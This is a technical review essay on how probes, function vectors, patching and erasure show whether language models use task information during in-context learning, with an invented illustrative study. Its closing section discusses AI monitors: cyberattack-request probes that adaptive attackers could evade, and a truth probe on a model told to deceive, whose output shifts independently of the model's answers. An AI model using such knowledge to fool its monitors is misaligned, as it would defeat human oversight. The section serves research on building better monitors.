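Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because the model's accuracy curve did not match that of a system that answers perfectly once a word has appeared once or twice in the prompt. But this comparison rules out only perfect copying. An induction circuit that becomes more reliable as the prompt includes more transitions could improve gradually, as the model did.

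*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that, after seeing a long walk on a 6 × 6 grid, a model did well on a short new walk, and suggests that the model was not relying only on copying. But a new walk can consist of steps the model has already seen, so the result is evidence against copying only to the extent that the individual steps were new.

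In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on a grid or a ring of 16 words, ending at the same word. They copied the activation at the last token from a run on one graph to a run on the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the neighbours in the first graph. On a scale where 1 means the preference moved all the way, the effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

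The figure for layer 30 is almost inevitable because, that late in a 32-layer model, the activation at the last token largely determines the next word, however the model arrived at it. To test for copying, Kowalyshyn and colleagues separately examined neighbours whose link to the last word had never appeared in the prompt they patched. The patch eventually raised these words' scores too. But the activation came from the other prompt, where the model had probably seen those links many times in 1,400 steps. An induction circuit could have found the words there, and the patch would then have transferred them. A better test would leave the same link out of both walks and check whether the model still predicts it from the shape of the graph.

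Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering experiment is more informative. They subtracted the average activation for rings from the average for grids and added the difference to new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference 0.449 of the way towards the grid, compared with 0.019 for random vectors of the same length and −0.006 for a vector calculated with shuffled labels. The model evidently responds to a general difference between the two graphs. The vector was much less effective at raising the scores of neighbours that the prompt had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that induction and an inferred structure work together. Their results fit this explanation but do not yet clearly distinguish it from induction alone.

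The most direct test of the geometry is a replication that Ransome published on a personal blog, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* Ransome combined the main directions of the map from ten walks over the same grid into a three-dimensional subspace and removed it while the model ran. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace gave 89.7%. With the top 32 previous-token heads already removed, removing the subspace as well lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing.

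So the model does use something in that subspace, and calling the geometry a pure by-product goes too far. It is less clear that the model uses the geometry as a map. The subspace was chosen because the 16 words differ along it, so removing it also makes the words harder to tell apart, which would hurt an induction circuit too. The random subspace is a weak control, because activations vary little along three directions picked at random from 4,096. Park and colleagues' preliminary intervention is ambiguous in the same way. They shifted the last word's activation along the two main directions to another word's position, which had some influence on the predictions. But the shift also makes the activation more like the other word's, so a circuit that only copies would also predict that word's neighbours.

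## Vectors and attention heads that drive the task without being the most readable

A probe can read task information that has little effect when researchers transplant it. Conversely, a vector or an attention head can change what the model does even though the usual ways of reading activations find little there. Three studies from 2026 report such cases, but how much they show depends on what the researchers tried to read, which was not always the task.

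### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, past tenses and first letters, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight prompt templates. For each template and layer, Nadaf averaged the last-token activation over 15 prompts with five worked examples each, then subtracted the average for the same 15 queries without examples:

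v = average with examples − average without examples.

Nadaf added this function vector to the last token of new zero-shot prompts, trying many layers and strengths, and counted steering as successful if the best accuracy was above 10%. For comparison, Nadaf applied the logit lens to zero-shot activations without the vector, and counted the lens as successful if the correct token was among its top ten on more than 10% of prompts at the best layer.

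Nadaf expected to find many tasks where the lens could read the answer but the vector failed to steer the model. Across the 72 combinations of task and model, the other mismatch was more common:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

The most striking case is the capital-city task in the base version of Llama. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave an accuracy of 0.880 with the best of the eight templates and 0.665 on average across them, but the lens never scored above 0.056, which it reached only at the last layer. The model scored 0.08 with the query alone and 0.84 with five examples.

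The vectors themselves were also hard to read. When Nadaf passed them through the output matrix, even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy gave high scores to fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers. This is plausible and unsurprising, since a vector averaged over 15 queries with different answers can't specify any one of them. The conclusion also fits the timing, since answers typically became readable with the lens about 12 layers after the layer where adding the vector worked best.

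### What the lens could have found

The lens tests whether the answer is decodable, so its failures don't show whether the task is. The function vector is a difference between averages, so it is the direction a nearest-centroid classifier would use to tell prompts with examples from prompts without them. The classifier's accuracy would depend on how much individual prompts vary, which Nadaf did not measure. Subtracting the average for one task from the average for another would give a task probe in the same way.

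The lens and the steering score also come from different runs. At the last layer, the lens performs the same calculation the model uses to choose its next token, so a score of 0.056 there means the unsteered model rarely ranked the capital among its ten most likely next tokens. Adding the vector then made the model do something it would not otherwise have done, which is the purpose of function vectors.

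Nadaf also tried a tuned lens, which adjusts the scale and offset of each number in an activation before applying the output matrix. It closed only one of 14 gaps between steering and reading. For capital cities in base Llama, the tuned lens also scored 0.056. Nadaf takes the result as evidence that the different scale of earlier layers does not fully explain the lens's failures. However, Nadaf trained the adjustments to reproduce the last layer of the same unsteered runs, so the tuned lens is unlikely to find an answer that is missing from that layer.

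A better check is to apply the lens after steering. In base Llama, the lens still decoded the capital on at most 7.8% of prompts at any later layer. Nadaf suggests that the vector works through a pathway that the output matrix cannot decode. But this cannot explain a failure at the last layer, where the lens must decode the capital if the steered model starts its answer with it.

Unless Nadaf left out the last layer, the most likely explanation is that steering and the lens were scored differently. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens counted as correct only if it decoded the answer's first token at the next position. A model that wrote "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test and could fail the lens test.

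The same problem affects a comparison between model families. In instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens score for object colours from 0.012 to 0.918, while the lens scores of Llama and Gemma hardly changed on the tasks in the "steering only" cell. Nadaf proposes that function vectors rewrite the activations in Mistral but redirect later processing in the other two. Alternatively, Mistral may just begin its reply with the answer more often. Checking the first generated tokens would test this.

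The first-letter task accounts for three of the ten gaps, and its steering score is doubtful. The scoring seems to have ignored case in every task except capitalisation, so a model that merely repeated *apple* would get credit when the answer was *A*. In instruction-tuned Gemma, steering averaged 0.748 on this task and five worked examples gave only 0.15, and it would be odd for a vector extracted from examples to work five times as well as the examples.

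### A stronger probe for the answer

Nadaf's trained answer probe, tested against a shuffled-answer control, closed five of the ten gaps. The clearest case was first letters in instruction-tuned Gemma, where the probe scored 0.912, the control 0.346 and the lens 0.081. These activations contain the letter in a form that the output matrix does not decode, whatever the problems with the steering score.

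The result for capital cities in base Llama is weaker. The probe scored 0.396 and the control 0.125, on only 18 held-out countries. The probe did best at layer 2, which is very early for a model to have looked up a capital. In base Gemma, the same kind of probe scored zero, probably because the new capitals were not in the probe's training data. Llama's vocabulary is half the size of Gemma's and probably splits more names into shared pieces, so the Llama probe may only have learned which pieces are common.

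Nadaf describes the other five gaps as invisible to every decoder. Three involve object colours, where the control was too easy to be informative. The fourth involves first letters in base Llama, where the probe scored 0.331 and the control 0.309. The fifth involves synonyms in instruction-tuned Mistral, where the probe scored 0.049. But the probe scored 0.000 on past tenses in the same model, while the lens scored 1.000. The probe evidently fails when most answers are new to it, so its failure on synonyms is weak evidence that the activations lack the answer.

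### Recounting the cases

The size of the mismatch depends on how one counts. Nadaf's stated rule uses the average steering accuracy over eight templates, but the published totals match the accuracy of the best template. I recounted the cases from the paper's tables using the average:

| | Published | Using the average |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 58 | 53 |
| Steering only | 10 | 9 |
| Lens only | 3 | 8 |
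| Neither | 1 | 2 |

The two mismatches are then about equally common. However, three of the eight "lens only" cases mean little, because they come from a task that reverses the sentiment of a phrase. Nadaf scored the lens there on a choice between positive and negative, where guessing should score well above 0.10.

The sentiment task probably also explains why the paper reports ten "steering only" cases in one place and 14 in another. The count of 14 comes from the tuned-lens analysis. If that analysis scored sentiment by the first token, as it did the other tasks, four sentiment cases would move from "both" to "steering only", and the totals would match.

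Nadaf also states that steering accuracy "meets or exceeds" lens accuracy for every task on every model. The three "lens only" cases contradict this, and in the paper's detailed results the lens scores higher than steering with the best template in 12 of the 72 cases. Six of the 12 are sentiment cases, and another is translation into Spanish in base Mistral, where the lens scored 1.000 and steering 0.92. The results support the narrower claim that a function vector can often produce answers that the logit lens does not detect in the unsteered run.

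### Comparing heads by similarity

Function vectors from one of Nadaf's templates usually worked on the others. In base Llama, antonym vectors averaged 0.738 on their own template and 0.744 on different ones. But every template asked an open question in English. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied the format much more in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models on seven concepts, such as antonyms and cause-and-effect, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 in total, all with worked examples.

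They ranked the attention heads in two ways. One ranking used Todd and colleagues' average indirect effect, which measures how much a head's output helps a model recover the right answer on a corrupted prompt. The other used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Record the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
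3. Write 1 for each pair that shares a concept and 0 for each pair that does not.
4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the similarities and the ones and zeros.

A high score means that prompts with the same concept produce similar outputs whatever their format. Take four prompts, covering opposites and translation in open and multiple-choice form, and two invented heads:

| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Head A | Head B |
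|---|---|---|---|
| Open opposites, multiple-choice opposites | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Open translation, multiple-choice translation | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Open opposites, open translation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Multiple-choice opposites, multiple-choice translation | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Open opposites, multiple-choice translation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Multiple-choice opposites, open translation | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

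Head A scores 0.83, the highest possible score here because of the ties among the ones and zeros. Head B scores 0. If the ones instead marked pairs with the same format, the two scores would swap.

Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the heads with the largest effects to get a function vector, and those of the heads with the highest RSA scores to get what they call a concept vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same prompt format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even for different concepts. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so letter answers don't fully explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, though some similarity within each format remained.

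The two rankings had few of their top heads in common:

| Heads taken from each ranking | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Two unrelated rankings would also share few of their top heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average, and two random sets of 100 would share about ten. The one shared head among the top 20 is close to chance, while the 28 among the top 100 are far above it. The heads with the strongest effects are mostly different from the heads that best group prompts by concept, but across the wider ranking, heads that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other.

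### Orthogonal vectors can share a concept

Opiełka and colleagues infer that if function vectors contain a format-independent concept at all, it is not linearly accessible, because the vectors for different formats are nearly orthogonal. This doesn't follow. Suppose the vectors are

| | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | (10, 0, 1) | (0, 10, 1) |
| Translation | (10, 0, −1) | (0, 10, −1) |

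The two vectors for opposites have a cosine similarity of 1/101, or about 0.01, so they are nearly orthogonal. Yet the sign of the third number identifies the concept in both formats, so a linear probe could read the concept without error even though the RSA score for concept would be 0.

RSA measures how much a property dominates the overall similarity between vectors, whereas a probe can detect a property that accounts for only a small part of the vector. The heads with the largest causal effects may therefore be as readable to a probe as the concept heads are. Researchers could check this by training a probe on the large-effect heads' outputs for open-ended questions and testing it on multiple-choice questions.

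### Concept vectors can steer too

To test whether concept vectors affect behaviour, Opiełka and colleagues built ambiguous prompts with three examples of one concept and two of translation into French. The models tended to continue with translation, and the researchers tried to steer them towards the first concept. The table shows an example from Llama 3.1 70B, where the query was *salty*. Its opposite, *sweet*, had a probability of 2% before steering.

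| Prompts the vector came from | Largest gain with function vector | Largest gain with concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open, English | *sweet*, +56 points | *sweet*, +49 points |
| Open, French | First piece of a French word, +31 points | *sweet*, +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | *sweet*, +35 points |

Function vectors usually had a larger effect when they came from the same format as the prompt. When they came from another format, they often pushed the model towards that format too. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms, so the vectors seem to have strengthened the concept while the prompt determined the language.

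Concept vectors had little effect on zero-shot prompts. In tests that patched single heads between formats, no concept head ranked among the five most effective for any pair of formats. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the concept heads do not seem to drive behaviour in these tasks. The evidence for multiple choice is weak, though, because even the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.01 or 0.02 when patched into multiple-choice prompts.

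Later layers respond to the concept vectors, since steering with them would otherwise have no effect. The model may therefore use them, but the experiments show that they are not enough to start a task when the prompt contains no clear sign of it. They may still help the model choose between tasks that the prompt does suggest. However, the steering multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, so it does not show that they matter at their normal strength.

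Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. Concept heads may detect the task while function-vector heads carry it out, or concept heads may be a backup. Ablation could help distinguish these explanations. If concept heads supply the function-vector heads with the task, removing all the concept heads should lower few-shot accuracy. If they are a backup, removing them should lower accuracy only if the function-vector heads are also removed. The paper reports neither test.

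### A strong direction that separates tasks poorly

The third case compares reading and intervention along a single direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they took the difference between average activations at text and image positions, then removed that direction while the model answered questions in text. Removing it at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 percentage points but raised accuracy on puzzles about who is lying by 2 points.

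They then tested how well single directions at layer 8 could distinguish two kinds of prompt. One kind asked whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point, and the other asked for the value of a logical expression. They used 250 prompts of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What the probe could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The direction with the strong causal effect | 0.540 |
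| One random direction, on average | 0.825 |
| The whole activation | 1.000 |

Each question in these prompts states what to do, and the description of the comparison mentions no worked examples, so the prompts don't involve in-context learning from examples. The two kinds of prompt also use very different words, which is probably why even random directions separated them well.

Zhang and colleagues measured the causal effect and the decoding on different pairs of tasks, which weakens their conclusion that the direction that best separates the tasks is not the one that controls spatial reasoning. Removing the direction hardly affected the navigation questions in this model, so its failure to distinguish them is less surprising. The score of 0.540 was only 1.49 standard deviations below the average for random directions, which is not unusual. A fairer comparison would decode the coloured-object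 questions against the lying puzzles.

Their results for other models show that removing a direction that separates tasks sometimes affects one task selectively and sometimes does not. In Chameleon-7B, a single direction at layer 5 separated navigation from logic perfectly, and removing it lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points while logic improved slightly. In BAGEL, which processes images for understanding and for generation along separate paths, a direction from the understanding path separated the tasks with 73% accuracy at the last layer, but removing it from the last seven layers had no significant selective effect on spatial tasks.

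### Separating tasks and changing behaviour

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect different directions to be best for reading and for steering. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average activations for two tasks, and suppose that the activations for both tasks have the same covariance Σ, which describes how they vary around their averages. The direction that best separates the tasks, relative to this variation, is

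w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).

Now let F be the model's score for one answer minus its score for another, and let *g* be the gradient of F with respect to the activation. A small step of length ε along a direction *u* of length 1 changes the score by about

ε(g · u).

The change is largest when *u* points along *g*. The directions *w* and *g* can coincide but need not, because the formula for *w* does not include how the model computes its output, and *g* does not depend on how far apart the tasks lie.

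For example, suppose the average activation (h₁, h₂) is (1, 0.5) for opposites and (−1, −0.5) for translation. The standard deviation is 2 for h₁ and 0.1 for h₂. The rest of the model computes the score 3h₁ + 0.1h₂.

| Direction | Distance between tasks, in standard deviations | Change in score per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| Best for separating, (0.5, 100) | 10.0 | 0.12 |
| Difference between averages, (2, 1) | 1.2 | 2.7 |
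| Best for changing the score, (3, 0.1) | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Like the unpenalised probe that Emneby and colleagues tested, the best probe here relies almost entirely on a quiet direction that has little effect on the output. The difference between averages, which Nadaf used to build function vectors, steers nearly as well as the gradient but separates the tasks much less well than the probe. Both numbers carry task information that the model uses, but it uses one much more than the other.

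In a real model, the gradient changes as the activation moves, so it poorly predicts the effect of adding a vector at several times its natural size. Researchers would have to measure that effect directly. They could train a task probe on few-shot activations, then separately add the probe's direction and a function vector of the same length at the same layer, and measure decoding and steering on the same tasks. None of the three studies makes this comparison for tasks inferred from examples. If the function vector had a large effect and the probe's direction had little, researchers should conclude only that the model responds to the task mainly along a direction other than the probe's, not that it ignores the task.

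## Which claim each result supports

Researchers who agree on a measurement can still disagree about what it shows, often because they describe it in stronger or weaker terms. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. They sorted both into three levels: association (A varies with B), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactual (for one particular input, changing A would have changed B). They placed "is decodable from" at the level of association, "is sufficient for" at the level of intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" at the counterfactual level.

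Between 47% and 54% of the claims were worded more strongly than their methods support, depending on how strictly one counts conventional phrases. About 12% used the strongest level of wording for evidence that showed only an association. AI models did most of the annotation, and their annotations agreed only moderately. The study measured wording, not what the researchers meant. Many people write "encodes" as shorthand for "is decodable from", and specialists probably read it that way.

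Joshi and colleagues place necessity at the top level, counterfactuals, because it requires knowing what stays fixed when an activation changes. This level fits language models awkwardly, since anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical. An ablation can therefore show whether the model needed that activation on that prompt, though showing what the activation contained is harder.

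### Eight results and their limits

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses the task demonstrated by prompts such as *hot → cold, big → small, clean →*. For each result, the table gives the strongest claim it supports, assuming good controls, and a slightly stronger claim that is tempting but that the result does not support. A site is a layer and a position.

| Result | Supported | Not supported |
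|---|---|---|
| A probe decodes the task at one site | A linear classifier can tell these tasks apart from the activations at this site | The model represents the task at this site |
| The same probe works in new formats | The task information has a similar linear form in all the formats tested | The model uses a format-independent code for the task |
| The probe does better on prompts that the model answers correctly | Decodability predicts success on these prompts | The model succeeds because the information is there |
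| A transplant at one site works | Inserting this activation here is enough to make the model do the task on these prompts | The model normally gets the task from this site |
| A transplant works only at many sites together | These activations are enough together, and the smaller sets tested are not | Each site holds a necessary part of the task |
| Ablating a component lowers accuracy | Accuracy on these prompts depends on the component | The component carries task identity |
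| A new probe fails after erasure, and accuracy falls more than after matched random removal | Accuracy on these prompts depends on the directions that make the task linearly decodable at this site | The model works out the task at this site |
| A later component reads the information | This component responds to the task information, and its response changes the answer | This component is the mechanism of in-context learning |

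Each claim in the last column depends on an assumption that the experiment did not test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three such assumptions for activation patching: the patched components account for every causal pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant circuit, and the measure of behaviour reflects the property of interest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends weakening a claim when the model does not itself use the pathway that the patch exploits, even if the patch changes the output as expected.

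A correlation between decodability and task success doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information, because an ambiguous prompt can make both the probe and the model fail. Comparing prompts of equal difficulty makes this explanation less likely, but testing whether the activation affects the answer requires intervening on it.

Erasure supports a more specific claim than ordinary ablation, because the new probe shows which information the edit removed. But erasure doesn't show where the model computes the task. Jiang notes that a quantity can be readable along one set of directions while the model uses it along an overlapping set, so erasing the readable set would damage both.

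To test whether a later head reads task information, a researcher can change that information in the head's input without editing the input to any other component. If the head's output and the model's answer both change, the head reads the information and the answer depends on it. Both measurements are necessary because a head can respond to the information with little effect on the answer. In Mohapatra and Bassett's models, late heads responded strongly to a transplanted task, but restoring either of the two heads tested barely affected the answer.

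### When the task decodes but a transplant fails

A failed transplant has many possible causes, and the order of the checks matters. For example, checking that a probe decodes the task rather than the format should come before erasure, because erasing a format signal would provide no evidence about the task.

1. Check the probe for confounds. Test it on new items in a new layout, among tasks that share their vocabulary. If accuracy falls to the baseline, there is no disagreement left to explain.
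2. Try other layers and positions. The layer where the probe does best is a poor guide to where an intervention will work. In a Pythia-160M model that Jiang trained to count open brackets, the probe did best at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. In a small Mamba network, the probe was perfect at several layers, so the choice of "best" layer was arbitrary. Deleting its direction cost 12–14% of the network's accuracy above chance at one of these layers and nothing at the next.
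3. Patch several positions together. The transfer that Cheng and Zhang achieved by replacing the activations for all the examples also worked in three other models, on four to nine of ten queries.
4. Erase the information at all of these positions, train a new probe to confirm the erasure, and compare the loss with that from matched random directions. If accuracy falls much further after the erasure, the model does depend on those directions, and the transplant probably failed because the target run lacked something else it needed.
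5. If accuracy holds up, call the information unused at that site. The claim covers only what the probe could recover, so a linear probe leaves non-linear information untested. The same intervention should also change behaviour at some other site, or the null result may be a fault in the code.

Few studies get as far as the last step. Li and colleagues, for example, stopped before erasure.

### When a transplant works but decoding fails

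This disagreement is more puzzling, because a successful transplant is itself a kind of decoding. Suppose activations from opposites prompts reliably make the model give opposites, and activations from synonyms prompts make it give synonyms. A researcher could then identify the task behind an unlabelled activation by inserting it and looking at the answers. The rest of the model acts as the classifier, so the activation must contain the information, and the problem lies in the probe or the scoring. Averaged vectors are an exception, because an average over many prompts can carry a clear signal even when each activation is too noisy to classify.

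Nadaf tried to decode the answer to the query rather than the task.

The next check is whether the probe could have succeeded. It may be too simple for the form the information takes, or its training data may not cover the test answers, as probably happened with some of Nadaf's probes. If the probe is too simple, a more powerful one may help, as long as its control score stays low.

If a suitable task probe still fails, the transplant result may be misleading, as it was for the month-shift vectors that transferred the wrong task. Researchers should check which task the patched model performs on individual queries, including those it answers incorrectly, before concluding that the probe is at fault.

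### An invented study

The following study and all its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a 32-layer model uses task identity when it gives a word's opposite, a synonym or a rhyme. All three tasks turn one English word into another, and the researcher uses the same query words for each. With five examples, the model answers correctly 84% of the time. When the examples pair unrelated words and so demonstrate no task, its answer fits the intended task 9% of the time.

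The researcher studies the final arrow and the arrows in examples two to five. The arrow in the first example comes before any answer, so it can't carry information about the task. The probes are trained on two layouts and tested on 600 prompts with new words in a third layout. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, but the probes have to beat 47%, the score of a classifier that sees only the letters in the prompt, because spelling reveals many rhymes.

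For the transplants, the researcher takes activations from a proper few-shot prompt with a different query and inserts them into a prompt with unrelated pairs. At the earlier arrows, the researcher inserts all four activations together. For the erasure, the researcher removes the two directions along which the average activations for the three tasks differ. As a control, the researcher removes two random directions along which the activations vary equally.

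| Measurement | Final arrow, layer 14 | Earlier arrows, layer 14 | Earlier arrows, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| Accuracy after transplant (9% without) | 63% | 10% | 31% |
| New probe's accuracy after erasure | 35% | 36% | 34% |
| Few-shot accuracy after erasure (84% before) | 41% | 82% | 66% |
| Few-shot accuracy after random removal | 81% | 83% | 82% |

The results agree at the final arrow. Transplanting the activation gives 63%, while random noise of the same size gives 8%, so the effect depends on what the activation contains. The worked examples raise accuracy from 9% to 84%. Erasure removes 43 of those 75 points, while the random control removes only 3. The same erasure lowers accuracy at naming capital cities only from 92% to 91%, so it has not simply damaged the model.

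The model keeps some of its ability after the erasure, perhaps because later heads retrieve the task from the examples again. A new probe with a hidden layer scores 58%, so some task information also survives in a non-linear form.

At the earlier arrows at layer 14, the probe decodes the task but the transplant fails, which is the first kind of disagreement. The probe has already passed the checks for confounds, so the researcher tries other layers. At layer 6, the transplant works on some queries and erasure lowers accuracy by 18 points, while at layer 14 erasure makes no detectable difference. The most likely explanation is that attention heads between these layers copy the task to the final arrow, after which the model no longer uses it at the earlier ones.

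The researcher could word the conclusion in three ways:

- Too strong: "The model represents the task at the final arrow, and this representation drives in-context learning."
- Too weak: "Activations at the final arrow correlate with the task, but we cannot say whether the model uses this information."
- Right: "On few-shot prompts for three word tasks, accuracy depends partly on the directions that make the task linearly decodable at the final arrow at layer 14. Inserting an activation from that site is often enough to select the task. At the earlier arrows, accuracy depends on such directions at layer 6 but not detectably at layer 14."

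The strong version generalizes from three tasks to all in-context learning and doesn't account for the accuracy that remains after the erasure. The weak version would be fair if the researcher had only the probe scores, but it leaves out two successful interventions.

### Use is relative

The right conclusion has to specify the behaviour, the site and the range of prompts, because changing any of these could change the result. Erasing the directions affects the three word tasks but hardly affects naming capitals, and the results at the earlier arrows show that the site matters. If every prompt began with "Give the opposite of each word", the model could get the task from the instruction, and erasing the task information at the example arrows might have no effect.

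Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* defines use relative to a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. Use is also relative to where the researcher divides the model into an upstream part, which produces the activation, and a downstream part, which turns it into an output. Decodability is also relative. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model and its training data.

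Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that tying representation to one task makes it explain too little. A map of Toronto explains how someone who has it can get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they can get between any other two points in the city. For Yetman, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in that behaviour.

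Yetman is right that a useful representation should explain the results of more than one test. But researchers have to show this generality by repeating the interventions with other formats, words and behaviours. Harding's definition is suited to reporting a single experiment, and Yetman's to a claim that several experiments support together. A narrow result doesn't necessarily mean that the candidate representation is a poor one. Pohl and colleagues note that a brain may represent a feature only when a task requires it.

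### Whether decoding is enough

Joshi and colleagues, Harding, and Yetman all require evidence that a model uses information before saying that the model represents it. Their main reason is that almost everything carries information about something else. Yetman's map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate, so the map does not represent the ink supply. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes probing's reliance on information rather than use as a general problem, although interventions can help validate a probe.

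Part of the dispute is over the word "representation". Harding notes that in machine learning any internal state of a network counts as one, so no decoding result is needed to call a state a representation in that sense. If a researcher claims only that information is available at a site, a well-controlled probe is the right evidence.

Monitoring is a stronger reason to accept decoding by itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language model asked to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. The probes are meant to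 identify dangerous requests, and they can do so whether or not Gemini uses the same information. Joshi and colleagues, who want causal evidence for most claims, praise this paper's wording because it describes how well the probes perform rather than how the model works.

Joshi and colleagues argue, in reply to the wider pragmatic view, that success on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. The Gemini probes had this weakness, since those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and even the improved versions did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. But Kramár and colleagues made the probes work on long prompts by changing how the probes combine scores across tokens, and made them generalise more broadly by also training them on more varied data. They did not need to find out what Gemini does with the information. A probe's failure on new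 inputs is therefore a reason to test it more broadly, but not necessarily to run interventions.

The case for interventions is stronger when a monitor is meant to detect something about the model's own behaviour, such as lying. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model had been told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into thousands of features, few of which are active at a time. Some features had a large weight in the probe and also strongly affected the model's answer. Removing 16 to 54 of these flipped 13% to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

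The random control is weak, because most features are inactive on a given prompt and removing them changes nothing. The difference between the first two groups was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used to choose the features. But removing the features that mattered mainly to the probe shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones (0.24 against 0.05), while changing fewer answers. A lie detector built on such features could therefore change its output while the model kept giving the same answer, and testing the detector's accuracy on ordinary prompts might not reveal this.
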